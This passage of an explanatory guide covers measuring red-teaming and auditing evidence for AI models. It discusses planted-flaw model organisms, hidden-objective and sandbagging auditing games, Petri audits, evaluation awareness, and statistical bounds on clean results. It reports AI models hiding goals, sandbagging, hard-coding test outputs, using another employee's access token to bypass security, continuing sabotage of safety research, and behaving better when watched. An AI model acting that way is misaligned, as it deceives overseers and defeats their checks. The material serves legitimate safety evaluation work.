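Smaller studies are quicker but leave more doubt. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison also includes only people who finished, and the finishers with AI may have differed from those without it, even if the original groups were similar. RAND's results on refusals may be more useful to a red team. Half of the participants with AI met refusals,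 and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages, which directly measures how much work safeguards create for ordinary users.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers should measure success at many points and record how people use the AI, instead of testing only whether uplift occurred. The email company could do this with 20 volunteers in an afternoon. It would learn where they got stuck, but not whether the assistant had raised their success rate from 20% to 30%. A full trial makes sense when fixing the flaw would block a lot of legitimate work, or when the company is deciding whether to release the assistant at all.

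## Testing red teams with planted flaws

A trial with people can only measure the harm of a flaw that somebody has already found. Suppose ten red-teamers spend two weeks with the email assistant and see no sign that it favours one supplier in the replies it drafts. The assistant may not have this bias, or the red-teamers may have missed it.

The company can estimate how much its red team misses by testing the team on a model with a known flaw. This model serves as a positive control, like a laboratory sample known to contain the substance being tested for. Researchers often call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

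The company first trains a copy of the assistant to favour one supplier. To check that the training worked, it asks each version 200 times where to buy paper. If the original recommends the supplier 20 times and the copy 140 times, the copy has the flaw. The company then trains the copy to deny the preference, because otherwise a tester could find it just by asking. Finally, it gives the copy to testers who don't know what is wrong with it, and records who finds the flaw, how long they take and which tool gives them the first clue.

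The testers should also get some copies without a planted flaw. Suppose one team examines six flawed copies and six clean ones, and reports problems in five of the flawed copies and one of the clean ones. Another team reports problems in all twelve. The second team has the higher detection rate, but its reports don't help the company tell flawed copies from clean ones. The company therefore needs to know each team's false alarm rate as well as its detection rate. The detection rate also affects how much the company can conclude when a campaign on the real assistant finds nothing.

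### A hidden goal and four teams

In March 2025, Anthropic described a contest of this kind, called an auditing game, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The researchers gave a model the goal of getting high ratings from its reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and then trained the model to conceal this goal. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

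*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one way that teams identified the goal. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable subject or idea, and looked at which features were active.

Four teams are too few to give a useful detection rate. With three successes out of four, the 95% confidence interval is 19% to 99%. The same people couldn't play again to narrow that range, because they now knew the answer.

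In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), AI agents replaced the human teams, since an agent can start again with no memory of its last attempt. Agents working alone found the goal 13% of the time. They tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to finding the goal.

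Pooling results, like repeating an attack, helps because each extra attempt is another chance to succeed. If four investigators work independently and each has a 13% chance of success, there is a 43% chance that at least one succeeds, though somebody still has to recognise the correct report. The email company could get some of this benefit by having its testers work separately for the first few days and then compare findings.

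Anthropic's agents may succeed less often on other models, because the company developed and tested them on the same game. They also lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not, so they are imperfect substitutes for human testers.

### Good tools that don't help

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of positive controls. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to each have one of 14 flaws, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They planted each flaw in four ways, producing 56 models.

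The researchers trained half the models on conversations in which an assistant displayed the flaw, and the other half on invented documents about tests in which the assistant had displayed it. Many of these models revealed their flaw when asked, so the researchers used automated red-teaming to collect such answers, rewrote them to remove the admission, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. The tougher of two versions of this training also penalised the original answers.

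The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with each model and, in all but one of the 13 set-ups, use an additional tool. After a fixed amount of work, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. This rule is generous, since developers would soon lose patience with a red team that filed ten reports for every real flaw. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each model and set-up.

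| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, with a second model writing varied prompts | 53.2% |
| The opening words of the model's answer, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques, with the investigator writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
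| Transcripts from an automated auditing tool called Petri | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity that push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best techniques did not help when the investigator had to write its own prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases like this, where a tool can produce good evidence without helping the investigator that uses it.

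Part of the gap arose because the investigator didn't use some of its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it could give the model raw text to continue, it never did so. Other tools were misleading. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

The investigator also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the flaw.

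How the researchers planted a flaw mattered as much as the choice of tool. On average across the tools, the investigator found 51.3% of the flaws in models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, but only 22.2% in models trained on conversations and given the tougher training. In this harder group, nine of the twelve additional tools did worse than chat alone.

This is a reason for a company buying or building a red-teaming tool to test it with the people who will use it. The email company could give the tool to a randomly chosen half of its testers and see whether they find more planted flaws than the other half. The company may also get more from a good collection of prompts than from another tool. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less of this help.

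### False alarms

Every AuditBench model has a planted flaw, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an investigator would accuse a clean one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) included harmless decoy models. Taylor works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. If a red team uses benchmark scores to choose its targets, sandbagging could lead it to skip subjects in which the model only seems weak.

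One group prepared five models. Two of them could do well on certain tests but did badly unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had no hidden abilities. The group could also give any of the models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

Another group had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers among five models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internals. It classified only one model correctly, catching one of the two sandbaggers but accusing all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average.

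In an earlier practice round with simpler models, transcripts and prompting had mostly worked. A team that stopped there would have greatly overestimated its methods.

Training was a good way to remove sandbagging. After the investigators trained a sandbagger on one correct answer to a test question, it performed at its full ability. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, even though developers cannot yet detect it reliably.

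The study used only ten models across both rounds and one group of investigators, so it can't provide a general false-alarm rate. But it gives a good reason to include decoys with strange habits. If an email assistant signs every message with a line of poetry, for example, a tester under time pressure could easily mistake that habit for evidence of a hidden goal.

### Automated audits with Petri

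Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates much of this kind of investigation. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An audit has four stages.

1. A person writes a "seed", a short description of a scenario to test. For the email assistant, it might describe an office manager who asks for help choosing between three suppliers, with the best offer coming from a supplier that the assistant may not favour.
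2. An AI auditor plays the office manager and invents the contents of the mailbox. It adapts to the assistant's answers, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach.
3. An AI judge picks out the important passages in the transcript and scores it for problems such as deception.
4. A person reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores and decides which contain real problems. The person can then rewrite the seed and run it again.

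According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), early auditors asked leading questions, gave up after one refusal, or bullied the model into behaviour that matters only if it arises without pressure. Anthropic reduced these problems but did not eliminate them. It also found that auditors were poor at inventing scenarios and did best with specific instructions, so a red team's own incident reports would be a good source of instructions.

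The first published run covered 14 models and 111 seeds. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, producing 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. Anthropic's internal audits are larger. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes about 2,900 investigations of each model, using a related system. In one of them, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had used another employee's access token to get past a security restriction, although it had written in its reasoning that this was "ethically questionable".

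An agent that Anthropic built before Petri, which also held many conversations in search of unspecified problems, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. A person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. In AuditBench, the investigator did slightly worse with transcripts from the first version of Petri than with chat alone, partly because of how it used them. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those that had none. With Petri, the investigator found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without it, but found an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60.

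Petri's standard seeds mostly described dramatic opportunities for sabotage, which may explain why they missed more ordinary flaws. A team that uses Petri should write seeds for its own product and have some testers work without seeing the results.

Judges can be wrong too. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family, and it advises users to calibrate the judge on transcripts they have reviewed by hand. It also warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on how many seeds could have produced the behaviour. A deception score of 0.02 for the email assistant does not mean that it deceives 2% of its users. But a rise to 0.06 in another version, with the same seeds and judge, would be a good reason to read the transcripts.

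Harmless scenarios can reveal why a model behaves as it does. Petri's auditors found models that reported their employers' wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic then tried stories in which the supposed wrongdoing was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, and the models sometimes reported that too. The models seem to have responded partly to how the story was told.

Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, works with AISI's red team to develop the current version, *Inspect Petri*, which comes with more than 170 seeds.

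### From an internal signal to a behavioural test

Petri's judge examines only what a model writes and does. A red team that can also examine the model's internals may find clues that never appear in its answers. One AuditBench model expressed scepticism about regulating AI, but only when it discussed specific legislation. An investigator found this flaw using a sparse autoencoder.

1. It looked at the features that were active while the model responded to a set of general questions. Some concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government.
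2. These features suggested that the model might have an unusual attitude to regulation.
3. The investigator asked the model for its views on AI policy.
4. The answers revealed a bias against regulation that was specific to AI, which confirmed the hypothesis.

The investigator found this flaw in 8 of 16 runs with the sparse autoencoder but only 1 of 16 with chat alone. It found the flaw in 15 of 16 runs with each of two techniques that needed no access to the internals. Internal access is therefore a useful source of hypotheses, but not always the best one.

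A red team that finds a suspicious internal signal still has to test how the model behaves. Suppose a feature for one supplier's name is active whenever the email assistant discusses office equipment. The red team could send the assistant 200 pairs of requests, with each pair containing the same two offers but with the suppliers' names swapped. If the assistant keeps choosing the better offer, the signal was a false lead. If it keeps choosing the same supplier, the team has found a flaw it can demonstrate to people who have never seen the model's internals.

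Testers can also change the model's internal activity and observe the effect, a method called steering. They record how the activity differs between two kinds of prompt, such as honest and dishonest ones, and add that difference to the model's activity while it writes. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering revealed substantial bias in four decision-making tasks, while standard tests without access to the model's internals often failed to detect it. Since steering alters the model, the red team would still need to find out whether ordinary requests trigger the same bias.

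Developers have begun to examine the internal activity of models they release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that the methods the company tried as practical tools in its alignment assessment included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. Activation oracles are models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

The same assessment provides a real example of a behavioural test based on an internal signal. To check whether Opus 4.6 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with being tested and observed the model's behaviour again. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the card in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common. This supports that explanation but doesn't prove it, because suppressing the activity may affect more than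 the recognition of tests.

### When models recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a red team will underestimate how often the model misbehaves in real use. Suppose the email assistant leaks a document in 5% of real conversations about contracts, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the tests and behaves as usual in the rest, the red team will measure a leak rate of only 1%.

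The simplest way to estimate how often a model recognizes a test is to count how often it mentions one in its written reasoning. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more often than earlier models. But the count can be much too low. When AISI examined Mythos 5 for Anthropic, the model never mentioned a test in one set of scenarios and mentioned one only 1.3% of the time in another. AISI then showed it pairs of records, one from real use and one an artificial copy, and asked which was which. Mythos 5 was right 84% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 was right 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

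AISI made its scenarios more realistic, which nearly eliminated the model's remarks about tests but barely reduced its ability to identify tests when asked. AISI also notes some evidence that models can recognise a test and act on that without mentioning it. So it does not treat good behaviour in its scenarios as reliable evidence of good behaviour in use.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two attempts to make automated audits more realistic. Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a program that checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a new one if the message seems implausible. With both changes, Claude models said they recognized a test less often, by a median of 47.3%. The reduction was 21.7% with the new seeds alone and 37.2% with the checking program alone.

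The changes also caused some models to miss the opportunities for misbehaviour, which Anthropic had placed later in the conversation and surrounded with ordinary material. A red team should check whether the model noticed the opportunity before counting good behaviour as a success. For example, if the email assistant never opened the message containing the temptation, the test doesn't show how it would have responded.

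If a model suspects it is being tested, a clean result is weakened more than a failure, because a model that misbehaves anyway has still shown that it can. In one of AISI's tests, the model took over a task whose earlier steps already included sabotage of safety research. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Claude Mythos Preview and 1% for Claude Opus 4.8. AISI cautions that a model may never encounter such a situation in real use, but a red team can still investigate what caused the increase.

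*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises the usual checks for underestimating recognition and for relying largely on evaluator models from the same family as the model under test. If the evaluators and the tested model share a blind spot, their agreement is weak evidence, so an evaluator from another company would help.

### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

The main objection to positive controls is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than an accidental one. Developers usually plant a flaw by training a model briefly on one subject, whereas accidental flaws arise from long training on many subjects.

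There is good evidence for the objection when testers can examine a model's internals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 models with planted behaviours to that of the models they were trained from. The differences revealed the purpose of the training even when the models were reading unrelated text. The paper concludes that these traces are "artificially strong" compared with those that realistic training would leave, and it recommends mixing as much unrelated material as possible into the training.

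Szablewski and colleagues tested whether planting a flaw more realistically makes it harder to find. They trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that the models showed their quirk about equally often. Quirks that the researchers had worked into a model's regular training data were usually among the hardest to detect.

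The researchers also had other models learn the quirks by imitating the original ones. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% in the imitators. Adding unrelated training material had no consistent effect on detection. In eight comparisons, it made detection harder twice, easier twice, and little different four times. The models were very small, so larger ones may behave differently.

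Planting can also make a flaw harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that planting a flaw can damage a model's general abilities. They used a gentler method to retrain 80 models from an earlier study. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the easier it tended to become to read the hidden behaviour from its internal activity. In a separate set of medical models, internal activity revealed more about a planted racial bias in models with better medical knowledge, but less about a planted gender bias in models that were better at conversation. These are correlations, so the damage may not have caused the differences.

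Deliberate concealment may also make planted flaws harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing, where investigators might have noticed. A model that learned to underperform by accident might hide it less well, but it could also adapt when testers tried to expose it.

The objection is therefore strongest for tools that examine a model's internals and are tested on models whose flaws were all planted in the same way. It applies less to red-teamers who can only chat with the model, because they never see the traces that planting leaves in its internals. But AuditBench's document-trained models were also easier to investigate by chat, so relying on any single planting method is unsafe.

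The email company would therefore plant the supplier habit in several ways and report a separate detection rate for each. If testers find 80% of the flaws planted with documents but 20% of those planted by imitation, an average of 50% would hide that difference, which is the most useful information. Missing even the easy ones would be a serious warning about the red team, while finding them all would be only modest evidence that it could find an accidental flaw.

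The company can also use accidental flaws from its past. It could give new testers the old version of the assistant that sent price lists to suppliers without approval, and see whether they discover the problem. Nobody planted that flaw, so the objection does not apply. But flaws that nobody has found yet are probably harder to find than one that somebody has already found.

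## What a clean red-team result proves

Suppose the email company sends its assistant 520 messages with hidden instructions, and the assistant obeys none of them. Before the company announces that its assistant resists prompt injection, it should work out how often an assistant could obey such instructions and still have a good chance of passing the same test.

Kaur shows how to do this in a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a company laboratory. Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary, and the central bound comes from a 1983 medical article. Kaur's contribution is to apply it to AI developers' claims.

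### The chance of finding nothing

The calculation is the same as for repeated attempts at one goal. If the assistant fails on each message with probability *p*, and the messages are independent, it gets through all *n* of them with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

An assistant that fails once in 1,000 messages has a 59.4% chance of passing a test of 520 messages. To bring that chance below 5%, the company has to test about 2,995 messages (from solving 0.999^*n* = 0.05).

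The formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

For 520 messages, the bound is 0.57%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the assistant obeys fewer than one in 174 messages of this kind. At 50 hostile messages a day, there could still be about two leaks a week.

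*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) raises the question of how much the remaining risk falls with more testing. Here, another 520 clean messages would halve the bound, and halving it again would take 1,040 more. The table below gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a flawed model passes.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed to bring the chance below 5% |
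|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

Kaur compared these requirements with the sizes of eight public test sets. Seven have enough prompts to meet the 5% standard for a failure rate of 1 in 100, but none has enough for 1 in 1,000. The comparison covers only size, since one of the eight measures over-refusal and another consists of multiple-choice questions.

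### How much a belief should change

The 59.4% is the chance that a flawed assistant passes. The chance that an assistant is flawed, given that it passed, also depends on how likely a flaw seemed before the test.

Suppose the assistant failed once in 1,000 messages, and the company's attempted repair either did nothing or halved that rate. The assistant would pass a test of 520 messages 59.4% of the time if the repair did nothing, and 77.1% of the time if it halved the rate. If the company thought the two possibilities equally likely before the test, a pass should lower its estimate of the chance that the repair did nothing only from 50% to 44%, so it has learned very little.

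If the two possible rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same clean result would lower the chance that the higher rate is the true one from 50% to about 7%. A clean result is good evidence against a failure rate high enough that the test would probably have found a failure.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur's example is a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator should approve a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. If the regulator starts from even odds, reaching that threshold takes 915 clean prompts when an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one fails half as often. It takes 9,204 if the unsafe rate is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

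Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. A model with that rate would fail about five times, so even a single failure suggests that the model being tested is the safer one. One failure counts against the model only when the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%, and it outweighs a clean result only below about 0.13%.

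These comparisons concern how often a model fails. A single reproduced failure still practically settles whether it can fail at all.

Showing that one version is safer than another takes even more prompts. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,679 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts each, the chance is 22.6%. The email company would do better to replay an attack that often works. If the attack succeeded 30% of the time before the repair, about 100 runs of each version would probably be enough to detect a fall to 15%.

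### When the trial is a whole campaign

Red-teamers change their approach after every answer, so their attacks have no fixed failure rate. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial and uses two detection rates. The first, *q*₁, is the chance that the campaign produces a failure in a flawed model. The second, *q*₀, is the chance that it produces one in an acceptable model. Developers can estimate both by giving the team some copies with planted flaws and some without. A clean campaign is then worth

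|log₂((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀))| bits,

where each bit halves the odds that the model is flawed. Kaur's rates for the two campaigns below are illustrative, not measurements of real teams.

| | First campaign | Second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate on a flawed model (*q*₁) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Detection rate on an acceptable model (*q*₀) | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Chance that a flawed model gets a clean result | 10% | 10% |
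| Chance that an acceptable model gets a clean result | 90% | 15% |
| Value of a clean result | 3.17 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Chance of a flaw, if it was 50% before | 10% | 40% |

Both campaigns would break a flawed model 90% of the time, so their attack success rates on flawed models could not distinguish them. But the second also breaks most acceptable models, and in the rare cases when it finds nothing, the model may be flawed and have passed by chance. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match the first campaign's 3.17 bits of evidence, if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable models on 0.05%.

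Real detection rates are rarely known so precisely. The team found problems in five of six flawed copies of the email assistant and one of six clean copies. At those rates, a clean result would seem to provide 2.32 bits of evidence that the real assistant is not flawed. But with so few copies, the true rates could easily be 60% for flawed copies and 30% for clean ones, and the same result would then provide only 0.81 bits. The evidence would be weaker still if the real assistant recognised the test and behaved better than the copies did.

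Counting the red-teamers' messages instead of their campaigns would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Suppose a red-teamer suspects that the assistant trusts messages from managers, and sends 100 messages that each build on the last answer. If the suspicion is wrong, all 100 are likely to fail together, so Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial requires another red-teamer to start from the beginning without seeing the first one's notes.

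Five independent campaigns like the first one in the table would together provide 15.85 bits of evidence, enough to cut the odds of a flaw by a factor of about 59,000. That figure depends on the campaigns being independent, which needs to be checked. If the five testers took the same training course and none thinks to test calendar invitations, they will all miss the same flaw.

### Similar prompts and unfamiliar users

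Benchmarks can also contain fewer independent trials than they seem to. Suppose the company wrote its original 500 messages by making 25 variations on each of 20 templates. If the assistant resists one variation, it will probably resist the other 24. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. If *ρ* is 0.1, the company divides by 3.4, so its 500 messages are worth about 147 independent ones.

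Kaur warns that this correction is approximate and that developers should not put the smaller number into the formula for the exact bound. A beta-binomial model, which allows the failure rate to vary between templates, handles the problem better. In this example, it gives an upper bound of about 1.2%, compared with 0.6% for 500 independent messages.

The same confusion can arise when testers collect several responses to each prompt. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 (2023) reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but did not say how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate that matters to them is the share of responses that were harmful, which could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%.

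Even with a large set of independent prompts, a developer learns little about how the assistant responds to people who write differently. If the email benchmark contains no messages in Portuguese, the assistant could fail on every Portuguese message and still get a perfect score. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average similarity was 0.18 to 0.19 within the benchmarks but about 0.06 between the benchmarks and the real requests.

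This confirms that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, but their designers never meant them to. The benchmarks could still resemble the requests of real attackers. Kaur could not check this because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist. Kaur thinks building such a collection is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

To estimate how a new model will behave in ordinary use, developers can test it on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next response. The share of bad responses is a forecast of how often the model will respond badly after release, which OpenAI can check once the model is in use.

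Most of the simulation's forecasts for OpenAI's GPT-5 series were within a factor of two to five of the rate in real use. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers attribute the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model, though it was more often right about behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

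The sample-size limit applies here too. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By Kaur's formula, the chance of missing it is 90%.

### What developers report

In a preliminary review of nine public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents reported how closely related the trials were. The newest dates from May 2025, so the review does not show whether developers' reporting has improved since.

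Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, filled out separately for each model and type of harm. The table below adapts the main fields to the email assistant.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Type of harm | An outsider gets the assistant to send a private file. |
| Method and unit of trial | A fixed benchmark, with each message as one trial. |
| Trials and failures | 500 trials, no failures. |
| Responses per message | One. |
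| Similarity of trials | 20 templates with 25 variations each, and a correlation of 0.1. |
| Upper bound on the failure rate | 0.6% if the messages are independent, 1.2% after allowing for the templates. |
| Detection rates | The share of flawed copies and of acceptable copies in which the same test finds a failure. |
| Resemblance to real use | Unknown, because the company has no collection of real attacks. |
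| Unfamiliar attacks | The success rate of attack types that the developers had not seen. |
| Permitted claim | With 95% confidence, the assistant obeys fewer than 1.2% of messages like these. |

Most of this takes almost no effort to report. The detection rate on acceptable models is the hardest field to fill in, because the company first has to establish that some models are acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit if there is no good estimate, which makes the clean result look weaker than it may be. For harms too rare for any practical benchmark to detect, the template requires developers to say so and to name the other evidence they rely on.

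### Forecasting failures before they happen

A test can reveal more if researchers measure how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating each request's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's response will show a certain behaviour. A request that the model has refused every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

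The researchers found that the highest probabilities grow predictably as the number of requests increases. If one request in *n* has an elicitation probability of at least *Q*(*n*), then for large *n*

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*),

where the researchers estimate *C* and *k* from the ten highest probabilities in a small test.

Suppose the email company finds that one hostile message in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of working, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of messages, one message in 10,000 will have at least a 0.2% chance, one in 100,000 a 1.7% chance, and one in a million a 6.5% chance. The company could forecast a serious problem without seeing any attack succeed.

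Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the settings they tried, 72% of forecasts for the single most dangerous request were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some were badly wrong. About a third of forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

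The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers do not adapt. A forecast based on attacks written in January would not cover a trick somebody invents in March. The researchers also checked the method only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, while popular models receive billions of requests a day.

Red teams can use the forecasts to plan their work. Jones and colleagues had to choose between a cheap model that could write many attacks and an expensive model that could write fewer but better attacks. Using their forecasts, they picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the difference between the models was very large, they were right 79% of the time.

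Most of these experiments used the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of any harmful answer using importance sampling. The researchers alter a copy of the model to make it less safe, sample answers from the copy, and weight each answer to correct for the change.

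Suppose the email assistant gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in 10,000 attempts, while the altered copy does so half the time. The copy is 5,000 times as likely to give a harmful answer, so each of its harmful answers counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. If 250 of the copy's 500 answers are harmful, the original's estimated failure rate is (250 / 5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers.

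Angell and colleagues' importance-sampling estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In their tests, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the 313 StrongREJECT requests when each was asked once, but to 74.0% when each was asked 10,000 times, although the judge's false positives may account for some of the increase. Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, so most outside red teams could not use it on a commercial model.

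Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast what happens when attackers keep repeating their attempts. They assume that the success probabilities of different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If attackers achieve a share *A* of their goals in *n* attempts each, the forecast for *N* attempts is

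1 − (1 − *A*) × (*n* / *N*)^*α*,

where the researchers estimate *α* from how the successes are spread across the goals. If attackers achieve 40% of their goals in 100 attempts and *α* is 0.3, they should achieve about 70% in 1,000. Forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

This method does not help a team whose attempts have all failed. The best-fitting value of *α* is then zero, so the formula predicts no successes however often attackers try, which is no better than assuming that the assistant is safe.

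### Can adaptive testing escape the limits?

Kaur's sample sizes are proportional to 1/*p*, so testing for a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many prompts. Kaur says the limit would change if someone showed that adaptive testing could improve on this scaling for rare harms. Two studies from September 2026 suggest that it sometimes can.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, looked for prompts that make models write far too much. They sent 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 that produced the longest responses. From these they generated 900 new prompts whose responses were all longer than the shortest of those 100. They again kept the tenth of prompts with the longest responses, and repeated the process until enough responses passed 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

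Each round covers a tenth of the cases in the round before. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, about a third of the responses in the fourth round passed the limit. The estimated probability was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts, and a behaviour ten times rarer would have taken only about 900 more.

The method needs no access to the model's weights, but it depends on a measure that rises gradually. Response length does, but the email assistant either leaks a file or doesn't, so the researchers would need some measure of how close it came to leaking one. Their random prompts were also unlike anything a real user would write, and using a different model to generate them changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. They checked the method's accuracy only for behaviours common enough to confirm by direct sampling.

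In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) went much further with a form of importance sampling. They trained altered copies of two small models to produce rare outputs more often, and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the simplest outputs, which only had to contain certain tokens, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling when the probability was below one in 10 million. But they tested outputs whose true probability they could verify, not harmful ones. They also kept the prompt fixed, so the method does not cover the range of users' requests.

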